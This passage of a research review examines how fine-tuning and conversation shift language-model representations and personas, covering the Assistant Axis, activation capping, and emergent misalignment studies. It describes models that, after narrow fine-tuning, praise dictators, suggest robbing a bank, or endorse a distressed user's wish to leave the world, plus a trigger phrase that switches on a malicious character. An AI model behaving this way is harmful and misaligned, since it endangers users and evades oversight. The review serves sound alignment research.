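But SAE scores can exaggerate small changes in activations. Suppose an SAE's dictionary contains snow (1, 0) and husky (0.8, 0.6), and the SAE keeps only the highest score. For the activation (9, 2.9), snow scores 9 and husky 8.94, so the SAE keeps snow. For (9, 3.1), snow still scores 9 but husky scores 9.06, so it keeps husky. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but their scores after this selection have a similarity of 0. Chopra's SAEs use thresholds instead of a fixed number of active latents, but a small change can also push a score across a threshold.

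The comparison lacks a control that randomly changes the original activations by the same amount. If that control also lowered the similarity of the scores to 0.56, the drop would be better evidence about the SAE than about fine-tuning. The same control would help interpret the low overlap between active latents in the feature drift study.

Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, changes more latents in an early layer (30) than in a late one (10). These counts come from selecting ten latents for each unusually disruptive direction of change, and the analysis found three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. They therefore don't measure how many latents changed overall.

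### The first steps of training

Comparing the overall shape of a set of activations also avoids depending on a dictionary. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) did this throughout fine-tuning. Persistent homology connects any two points within a chosen distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. In the earlier circle of seasons, neighbours are 1 apart, so the four seasons join into a ring at a distance of 1. Opposite seasons are 1.41 apart, so they connect at that distance and the ring fills in. The record, called a barcode, therefore contains one loop that lasts from 1 to 1.41.

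The team fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on answers that people preferred for being helpful, harmless or a mixture of both. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. At each checkpoint, they computed barcodes from the activations at the last token of 250 prompts, then measured how much the barcodes had changed since the previous checkpoint.

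Most of the change came early. The loops changed fastest after 15 to 20 training steps in Gemma 3 1B and after 5 to 10 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B, with 32 examples in each step. As a check against chance, Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the order of the checkpoints. In 11 of 12 cases, significantly more of the change fell in the first third of training in the real order than in the shuffled orders. The same early burst appeared when they retrained three models with different seeds.

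During the burst, the three kinds of training data had indistinguishable effects, with *p*-values between 0.92 and 0.998. By the end of training, the effects differed, mostly in size and less in direction. But the repeated runs covered only the early period, so each later result comes from one run per data set and could partly reflect chance. The three base models moved in the opposite direction from Phi-3-mini on one measure of how evenly the clusters merge. Phi-3-mini was the only model that had already received instruction training, but it also differs in design and pretraining, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of that earlier training.

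Barcodes can show when a reorganisation happened, but not which concepts it involved. If winter and spring swapped places on the circle, the distances between neighbouring points would stay the same, and so would the barcode. The early burst may not depend on preferred answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text or unselected dialogue might also produce it, but Malhotra and colleagues didn't try either.

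## Whether the Assistant persona holds through a conversation

Chat training teaches a model to answer as one character, usually called the Assistant, but the model can still speak as others, such as a pirate or a ghost. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps where the Assistant lies among such characters and measures whether models stay there as a conversation goes on. The researchers studied the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and acknowledge that none is a frontier model.

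### A map of 275 characters

The team used another language model to write 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and hive, and five instructions for playing each one. Under every instruction, each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model decided whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The team then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the words of the responses that played the role fully, and separately over those that played it partly. They also collected 1,200 responses from each model in its normal character.

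Principal component analysis showed that these averages vary along fairly few dimensions. Four components explained 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, eight did so in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The numbers are low partly because averaging cancels most of what is specific to one question. In ordinary chat responses, these components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations.

The first component runs from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to roles such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. The roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between any two of the models. The models agree less on later components. On the second, Qwen and Llama still correlate at 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with either is below 0.61, and Gemma's third component is nearly unrelated to those of the other two models. The default Assistant is about 3% of the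 range from one end of the first component, and much nearer the middle on the next nine.

Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis directly:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{h}_{\text{role } i}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and the sum covers the *n* roles the model played fully. At the middle layer, this direction has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models.

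The list of roles affects what the analysis finds. A list with many ghosts and consultants will tend to produce a component that separates them, and an Assistant that writes like a consultant will land at the consultants' end. So the axis might measure how sober the prose is and have little to do with character. Steering gives some evidence against this. When Qwen is told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answers that it is Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. A change of style alone would not supply a name and a career. The axis does seem to partly reflect style, though, because stronger steering often led to mystical, theatrical prose.

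### A base model given the chat model's words

The team tested whether pretraining had already produced this map by running the responses that Gemma's chat model had written in character through Gemma's base model and repeating the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default Assistant again lay at one end of the first component. The averages for individual roles matched even more closely, at above 0.99, but this adds little evidence if the averages still contained the large part that all activations share, as they probably did. A shared part like this also made dog and cat look similar in the toy model.

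Much of the similarity could arise because both models were processing the same text. A bard's answers contain different words from an analyst's, and any network that registers the difference will tend to separate them. Galichin and colleagues also found that base and chat activations for the same text are very similar on most tokens, so two analyses of the same responses would be unlikely to differ much.

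The result shows that chat training left the model's encoding of these texts largely unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the base model arranges characters this way when it writes for them. One control would be to average fixed word vectors over the same responses and measure how much of the first component remains. A stricter control would be to have the base model write its own dialogue for each character, perhaps by continuing a play script, and analyse those activations.

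A steering experiment comes closer to this, because the base models wrote their own text. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models' activations while they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The models wrote 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

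The base models' later layers therefore respond to this direction in a way that makes sense for a character, and the chat model's wording cannot explain that. But Lu and colleagues describe no comparison with random directions or with a direction for something like formal writing, which might also shift the characters from mystics to consultants. Steering also doesn't show that the axis is the main way characters differ in a base model. There is a good case that the chat model inherited the direction from pretraining, but a weaker one that it inherited the whole map.

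### Which conversations move the model

To study longer exchanges, the team had three other language models play the user in turn. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like exchanges and philosophical discussions about AI, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each area. The model under test received no special instructions. After each turn, the team averaged its activations and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis.

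The models stayed close to the Assistant end in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, although Gemma moved somewhat, probably because some users wanted a particular creative voice. All three models moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Llama moved furthest when the subject was AI. Lu and colleagues show the movement as curves and give no single figure for its size. Such a figure would mean little by itself because the scale of activations differs between models.

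The user's latest message seems to matter most to where a reply falls on the axis, although "drift" suggests a slow slide. A simple regression using only the wording of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies to requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits tended to fall near the Assistant end, while replies to emotional disclosures and to demands that the model describe its inner experience tended to fall far from it.

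These figures don't show how much the earlier conversation contributes. A message about a failing test belongs to a coding conversation, and coding conversations stay near the Assistant end throughout, so the regression may partly reflect the type of conversation. Adding the model's previous position to the regression, and fitting it separately for each type, would separate the message's effect from that of the earlier conversation.

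A single case fits the view that movement is easy to undo. The team told Qwen at the start of a conversation to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's position fell at once, then rose as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but once its position was back in the normal range, it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

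Position on the axis is also somewhat related to harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave models one of the 275 roles and asked a harmless question, then a harmful one. When the first reply lay further from the Assistant end, the second tended to be more harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles lay about equally far away, and the demon was considerably more harmful. Distance from the Assistant therefore indicates that the model has left its usual character, but is much less useful for identifying which character has replaced it.

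### Keeping the model near the Assistant end

The team then tested what happens when a model cannot move so far. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor τ for the projection onto the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v\cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the direction *v* has length one and the floor is 6, an activation that scores 4 gets 2*v* added and one that scores 9 is unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would shift both. Lu and colleagues applied the floor at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set it at the 25th percentile of the scores in the responses from their persona experiments.

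Capping was tested on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a malicious character and ask for something harmful. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut that rate by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

The team tried many combinations of layers and floors and chose the best using these same prompts and tests, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. It also concerns characters that a prompt imposes outright, not gradual drift. The evidence on drift comes from a handful of conversations, which the team replayed with the same user messages but with capping on. In one, a user came to believe that they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen's original replies encouraged the belief,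 while the capped replies stayed measured and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

These cases suggest that position on the axis affects behaviour as well as correlating with it. But there are few of them, and most of the users were simulated. None of the four ability tests covers fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its default character and capping would presumably reduce performance most.

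### A direction whose meaning changes

Lu and colleagues calculated the axis from single questions and answers, then used it to measure later turns. This assumes that the direction means the same thing at turn 15 as at turn 1. The toy model's youth scores for dog and puppy could swap partway through a conversation, so that dog scored 12 and puppy 4. The line through activation space would stay the same, but anyone still using it to measure youth would get the answers backwards.

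The factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B reversed in this way during the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed to the model, and its answers changed in parallel. These are the percentages that agreed with what the team counted as the factual answer:

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
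| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Its consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The team included the chakras conversation, which ends with the AI describing itself as a god, because its right answers are less open to dispute than those about consciousness.

Other models had written both conversations. To test whether this mattered, the team sent the user's side of the consciousness conversation to Gemma and let it write its own replies, adjusting the user's messages slightly where those replies required it. The direction reversed in much the same way. Having the transcript in its context is therefore enough to produce the change, even if the model didn't write the earlier replies.

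The team undid a good part of the reversal in the scores for questions about chakras by adding a final exchange in which the user asks for a review of the conversation and the AI criticises its own answers. Unexpectedly, the margin between right and wrong answers to general questions also shrank, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

General knowledge looks steadier partly because the team measured it at the layer where the direction best separated right from wrong answers to general questions. Their criteria included performance during the long conversations, so they would have rejected a layer where general facts had become scrambled. The 95% accuracy doesn't depend on that choice, so the knowledge clearly remained available to the model. It is less certain that one fixed direction can find it. When the team used an unsupervised method, which looks for a direction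 without using the correct answers, they often scored below chance on general questions after a long conversation.

Steering also became unreliable. The team fitted another direction just before the answer, where it could still influence what the model said. With no prior conversation, pushing along this direction made the model more likely to answer yes. The same push made yes less likely after the chakras conversation but more likely after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation can fail in another.

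The same problem could affect the Assistant Axis. If its meaning changed during a philosophical discussion, a lower score would not necessarily mean a less Assistant-like model. The capping results make a complete reversal of its meaning unlikely, at least in the replayed conversations, because raising the score still had the expected effect. Researchers could check this directly by asking the model to play the 275 roles at the end of a long conversation, recalculating the axis from those responses, and comparing it with the original.

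### Movement on a fixed map

Some of a model's judgements should change during a conversation, such as how happy a story seems as it progresses. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave a language model each story up to one sentence, then up to the next, and each time asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. They did this for six emotions and a set of genres. To allow for uncertainty, they averaged all the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it.

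In one story, happiness drops when the hero falls into a hole, sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reverse when he rescues them. The team also recorded activations at the last word of each portion of text, with no question attached, and linear probes trained on other stories predicted the ratings well from these activations. At least for emotions, the directions seem to keep their meaning as a story unfolds. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that plainly fictional stories disturbed the factuality direction much less than conversations did, though the concepts are too different for a close comparison.

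Bigelow and colleagues then compressed both the ratings and the activations into a few dimensions and measured the distances between emotions in each. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.92, and the same comparison for genres gave 0.89. Six emotions give only 15 distances, and each emotion appears in five of them, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be with 15 independent measurements. Shuffling the emotion labels in one set, which allows 720 arrangements, would better test whether the correlation could be due to chance. The team fitted a single map to all the stories, so their results can show movement across the map but not a change in the map itself.

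Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for changes of both kinds. They asked 16 models from four families about 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, each in its original form, in paraphrase, in a different format, with added context and in other languages. They recorded the activation just before the answer and used the Jacobian lens to make activations from different layers comparable.

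Much of the movement was the same for every item. Switching to another language, for instance, can shift all the activations together, much as the text before a day of the week shifts the whole circle of days. For each type of rewording, the team found the combination of shift, rotation and change of scale that best returned the items to their original positions, leaving out the item they were about to test. This removed 93% to 96% of the squared movement. They scored what remained as

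$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

where *d* is the remaining distance from the original position, divided by the typical distance between two facts of the same kind. (They took the median over the types of rewording and averaged over the last quarter of the layers.) A fact that ends up as far from its starting point as a different fact would be has *d* = 1 and a score of 0.5.

For factual questions, average scores ran from 0.30 in the smallest OLMo-2 model to 0.64 in the largest Llama. The average was below 0.5 in nine of the 16 models, so even after the correction, the average fact in those models moved further than the typical distance to another fact of its kind. Yet when the team ranked the distances between facts of the same kind under two wordings, as in representational similarity analysis, the ranks correlated at between 0.80 and 0.92. These findings are compatible because if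 each fact moves a similar distance in an unrelated direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, all the distances between facts grow by roughly similar amounts and stay in the same order.

How much a fact's activations move when a question is reworded is somewhat related to whether the model still answers correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested with a new type of rewording on questions it had first answered correctly. It got 84% right when the activations had been relatively stable under the other types of rewording, and 66% when they had not. But after Shi and colleagues controlled for the model, the kind of fact and the type of rewording, the remaining movement improved predictions of which answers would change by only 1.2 points on a 100-point scale.

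They also tried patching, which replaced the activation for a reworded question with the one for the original question. This restored the right answer 87% of the time in the last quarter of the layers, compared with 7% for an activation from another fact of the same kind. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the layers, the two rates were almost equal. The late activations may largely contain the answer itself, in which case the stability scores partly measure whether the model is about to output the same word. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of layers, since ranking the 16 models by stability at 40% to 60% depth gave almost no agreement with the ranking from the last quarter.

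### What would have to persist

A model can therefore keep an axis while its position on the axis changes, and it can keep the relations among its concepts while each concept moves. For the Assistant persona, the evidence favours an axis that lasts and a position that changes with the conversation. To show that a fine-tuned character is stable, a study would need to find that the character's direction is still present at the end of a long exchange, that the model stays near the character's end of it, and that a given position still goes with the same behaviour.

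Philosophers have begun to use this research to ask which entity, if any, would have a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that the weights are hard to describe as one coherent individual because they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because several may share the work of one conversation while each handles many others. Beckmann and Butlin defend a third candidate, the model as it runs in a single conversation. They also argue that persona directions make two other views hard to dismiss, one locating the mind in a persona within a conversation and the other in a persona of the model.

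Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who rejects the earlier candidates, calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion, because only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of the computation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention passes forward far more than the transcript. By their count, when Llama 3 70B predicts the word after token 101, it draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions. But one could recompute everything in those channels from the transcript and the weights, so they add no information to what Birch already allows. Pimentel and colleagues made the same point about probes. The natural reply in both cases is that having the information already in a form the model can use may matter.

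Treating a persona as the individual also raises difficulties. The Assistant Axis is continuous, with no marked boundary between the Assistant and other characters. Each role's place on the map is an average over many separate responses, so it describes a repeatable way of answering and gives no evidence that anything lasted from one response to the next. An older view holds that the characters are merely products of role-play, and Lampinen and colleagues prefer this kind of explanation to one based on changed beliefs. Their replayed conversations also make it harder to argue that a persona's history matters. Gemma's activations reversed after a script written by another model, so a persona that seemed to have developed over many turns could equally have come from text that the model never produced.

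## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

A conversation can draw a chat model away from its usual character, but the change doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects persist across conversations, and it can change behaviour on subjects far removed from the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. In this research, a model is misaligned if its answers are malicious or encourage serious harm.

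How often narrowly fine-tuned models give misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### The same code with a different author

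Betley's team also trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The two models had learned to write nearly identical text, so neither the security flaws nor fine-tuning on code can explain the difference. With the new requests, the code implied a different kind of author, one doing what a teacher asked rather than carelessly or maliciously putting flaws into a stranger's program.

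The teaching version still changes the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on it write insecure code about as often as the others. They also gave some misaligned answers when the prompt included the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", which the original model did not. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), using questions set in a classroom. The misalignment disappeared when GPT-4.1 itself had written the insecure code used for training. The teaching requests may therefore have tied the misalignment to a particular context instead of preventing it.

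The control also works less clearly in smaller models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf also used a finer measure, calculating how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised this relative probability more than the teaching version did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. A first step on ordinary chat raised it even more. The case for an implied author therefore rests mainly on larger models.

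### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

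They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and average each latent's activation.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of them, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
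4. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment, and steer the fine-tuned models away from them.
5. Read the passages on which these ten are most active.

The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona latent, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers on the standard test. Several of the other nine latents were active on sarcasm or satire.

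Reinforcement learning gave some independent evidence. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, became misaligned when it was rewarded for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information about a bad character than a written answer does. The phrase "bad boy persona" still sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning.

Some of the 1,000 candidates might cause misalignment by chance. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on open models. They steered three of the models with latents selected for meanings such as manipulation or sarcasm, and with 50 others drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had amplified. The highest misalignment rate each latent produced at acceptable coherence averaged 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected latents and at most 0.2% for the random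 ones, so amplification alone doesn't make a latent cause misalignment.

Fine-tuning had also weakened latents connected with the Assistant. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

Like the feature drift study, these comparisons rely on a dictionary learned before fine-tuning, so a new concept could wrongly appear as a mixture of toxic and sarcastic characters.

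### Recovery and what it leaves behind

Wang and colleagues largely reversed the effect with very little data. They trained the insecure-code model for 35 more steps, with four examples in each. Misalignment fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. So few examples could hardly teach a model to be a helpful assistant from scratch, so the original character was probably still available.

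However, some of the training survived. The model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also cites a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that later training on harmless data can hide misalignment from general tests, even though it still appears on prompts that resemble the original training data. A recovery test should therefore include such prompts.

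### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Finding a toxic latent in a misaligned model doesn't show that the same structure guided the training. In July 2026, Nadaf tested this by fixing a subspace in advance. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote a response under a neutral instruction, then processed that same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the words were identical, the average difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking:

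$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(h_t^{\text{reckless}} - h_t^{\text{cautious}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the response. For each of four domains, including code, Nadaf collected many such differences and kept the four directions that best summarised them. The overlap between two domains is

$$\text{overlap} = \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of *U* and *V* are the two sets of directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others in its set. The score is 1 for the same subspace and 0 for subspaces at right angles. It averaged 0.51, while random subspaces would score 0.0008.

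This is a weak baseline, because almost any two contrasts drawn from real text will overlap more than random directions. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.80. More usefully, the shared persona subspace overlapped the shared style subspace by only 0.18, so the persona subspace doesn't merely capture style.

Nadaf then used the persona subspace in four interventions:

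| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | Misalignment falls from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Add it to the model without any fine-tuning | Misalignment rises from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment from an equally large random vector |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | Misalignment is 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
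| Remove it only while the fine-tuned model answers | Misalignment falls by 36% | No reduction with a random subspace |

The intervention behind the first result also stopped the model from learning its narrow task. Its score for consistently giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.90 to 0. A model that never learns to give bad advice has nothing to generalise, so this experiment can't show that the subspace carries only the broad effect. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one domain may already be part of the same disposition as the broader behaviour, but acknowledges that removing the subspace might instead have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character, or any character.

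The random control is also weaker than it looks. It removed the same number of directions at the same layers but probably much less of the activation, and Nadaf ran no control that matched the amount removed. Nadaf did directly test whether removing the subspace had simply disturbed the Assistant, since the subspace overlaps with the direction of the Assistant Axis. Misalignment was still 0.0% when that direction was left in place.

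Adding the subspace more strongly increased misalignment in steps, and at least 98% of answers were coherent. This is less surprising, since the direction came from telling the model that the speaker was reckless, but it shows that the unmodified weights can already turn this signal into broadly harmful answers.

Nadaf also removed the subspace from the gradient, which specifies how training adjusts the weights. This stops the affected weights from learning to write directly along those directions. Misalignment developed anyway, and the model learned its narrow task nearly as well. Fine-tuning may therefore adjust other directions that later layers convert into the persona signal. But this experiment trained fewer of the model's components than the activation experiment did, so the two differ in more than where Nadaf removed the subspace.

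Nadaf studied only one model, which had already received chat training, so the subspace could have come from either pretraining or that later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for an early origin. At each of 17 pretraining checkpoints, they had OLMo-3-7B continue stories about a character called Alex, described as either harmful or harmless, and took the difference between the average activations for the two descriptions. After 0.22% of pretraining, the resulting "evil" direction could already steer the model. It could also steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

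A direction for evil characters therefore exists long before anyone trains the model as an assistant. It may not be the same structure as Nadaf's subspace, which came from a different model and a different contrast. Repeating Nadaf's extraction and removal experiment on a base model would test whether they are the same.

### Villains in pretraining text

Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of text the persona latents correspond to. The pretraining data of their four models isn't public, so they used a million web documents from an open collection instead. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated 23 latents that could cause misalignment. Stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking or cynical opinion pieces ranked near the top.

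This shows which texts activate the latents, but not that such texts created them. Vetter and colleagues tested one consequence, which was whether fine-tuning on the documents would make a model misaligned. They prepared three kinds of training data:

- Raw documents, each presented as the answer to "Tell me about this".
- Cleaned documents, which kept the human author's content and tone, each paired with a user request written to suit it.
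- Synthetic pairs, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote both a new request and a new answer, using the document only as a source of ideas.

Fine-tuning on the raw documents mostly made the models produce text resembling web pages. With 1,000 cleaned documents, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and incoherent ones 32% of the time. With 1,000 synthetic pairs at the same learning rate, it gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones 9.6%. Synthetic pairs based on random documents led to misaligned answers only 4.0% of the time, so the subject matter contributed too. All these misalignment rates are well below the 25% to 35% that harmful advice data produced in the same model.

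Putting villainous text in dialogue form is not enough to change the Assistant, because the cleaned documents were already written as a request and a reply. The reply may also have to read like something an assistant would say, or it may have to be written by a language model. Vetter and colleagues leave this open, and propose testing it with replies written by people. They also suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. If so, a villainous reply to a user would have more effect than a villain in a story, because the story gives the model little information about the assistant.

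When a model is trained on dialogues, each reply may teach it about the speaker as well as the subject. Training could then change the model's character by linking a persona the model had already learned to the assistant's turns, without reorganising its concepts.

### A persona that depends on context

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that malicious answers after harmful fine-tuning are concentrated on prompts similar to the training data. If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil persona, one would expect malice across all sorts of questions. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt, as one minus the cosine similarity of their activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers afterwards, with an average rank correlation between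 distance and malice of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the team used the best layer and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation.

Format also affected the result. Changing the format of the data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average across data sets. The directions associated with misalignment also varied. In one model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced directions with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice even increased misalignment.

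Because all three of Nadaf's separately fine-tuned models had learned from bad advice in a similar format, this qualifies the finding that they had moved in nearly the same direction. Other parts of the mechanism may be shared more widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads, the separate units within an attention module, recur in every fine-tuned model it examines. The toxic persona latent was also active in GPT-4o models trained on code and on advice.

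Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation, partly because telling a model to be evil produced no such relation with distance. Their results are strong evidence against a complete switch of persona, but they are compatible with a persona that some contexts bring out more than others, a pattern the classroom questions also showed. The Assistant's position already varies with the user's latest message, so there is no reason to expect a toxic persona to be equally strong everywhere.

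### A new character or a damaged cast

In January 2026, Su, Zhou and colleagues proposed in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning changes a lasting internal disposition, which they call character. To test this, they fine-tuned models on the same user questions, paired with either incorrect answers or answers GPT-5 wrote in an openly evil character. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the incorrect answers lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but produced almost no misalignment. The evil answers produced far more misalignment and left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

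The comparison is less informative than it seems. The evil answers already contained the malice that the test measured, so the models had to generalise less. The incorrect answers barely produced the effect that the theory is supposed to explain, although Nadaf found clear misalignment after training the same Qwen model on bad advice. Su and colleagues also showed that activations along an evil direction rose with the strength of evil behaviour, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

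In a more useful experiment, they trained models on 500 malicious answers to requests that began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers to requests without it. The malicious character appeared when the trigger was present and otherwise stayed near its original level. A model can therefore acquire a malicious character while keeping its ordinary one.

Costa and Vicente argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (May 2026) that fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to represent different characters. They had four models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times per character and compared each original model with versions fine-tuned on either insecure or secure code.

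After insecure-code training, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, compared with 19% originally and 48% after secure-code training. The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente define robustness as one divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers. Across the four models, it fell by 75% after insecure-code training and by 60% after secure-code training, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly, so the changes don't look like a general decline.

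For evidence inside a model, they recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 characters and measured how many directions the differences among them occupied. If λᵢ is the variance along the *i*th principal component, the participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Four components with equal variance give a ratio of 4, while variances of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 16/10 = 1.6. A lower ratio after fine-tuning means the characters differ in fewer ways than before. Moving every character the same distance in an evil direction would not change the ratio, because the differences between characters would stay the same.

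In the last layer, the ratio fell 10.5% after insecure-code training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two was only half a point. Each fine-tuned version came from a single training run, so another seed could change these figures. The result suggests that the model lost some variety near the output, but not that it lost its whole range of characters.

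The questionnaire also provides evidence against a simple change of character. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell. Most models trained on insecure code, answering without a role, rated all the moral values highly, including care and fairness, so the toxic characters tested can't account for their answers.

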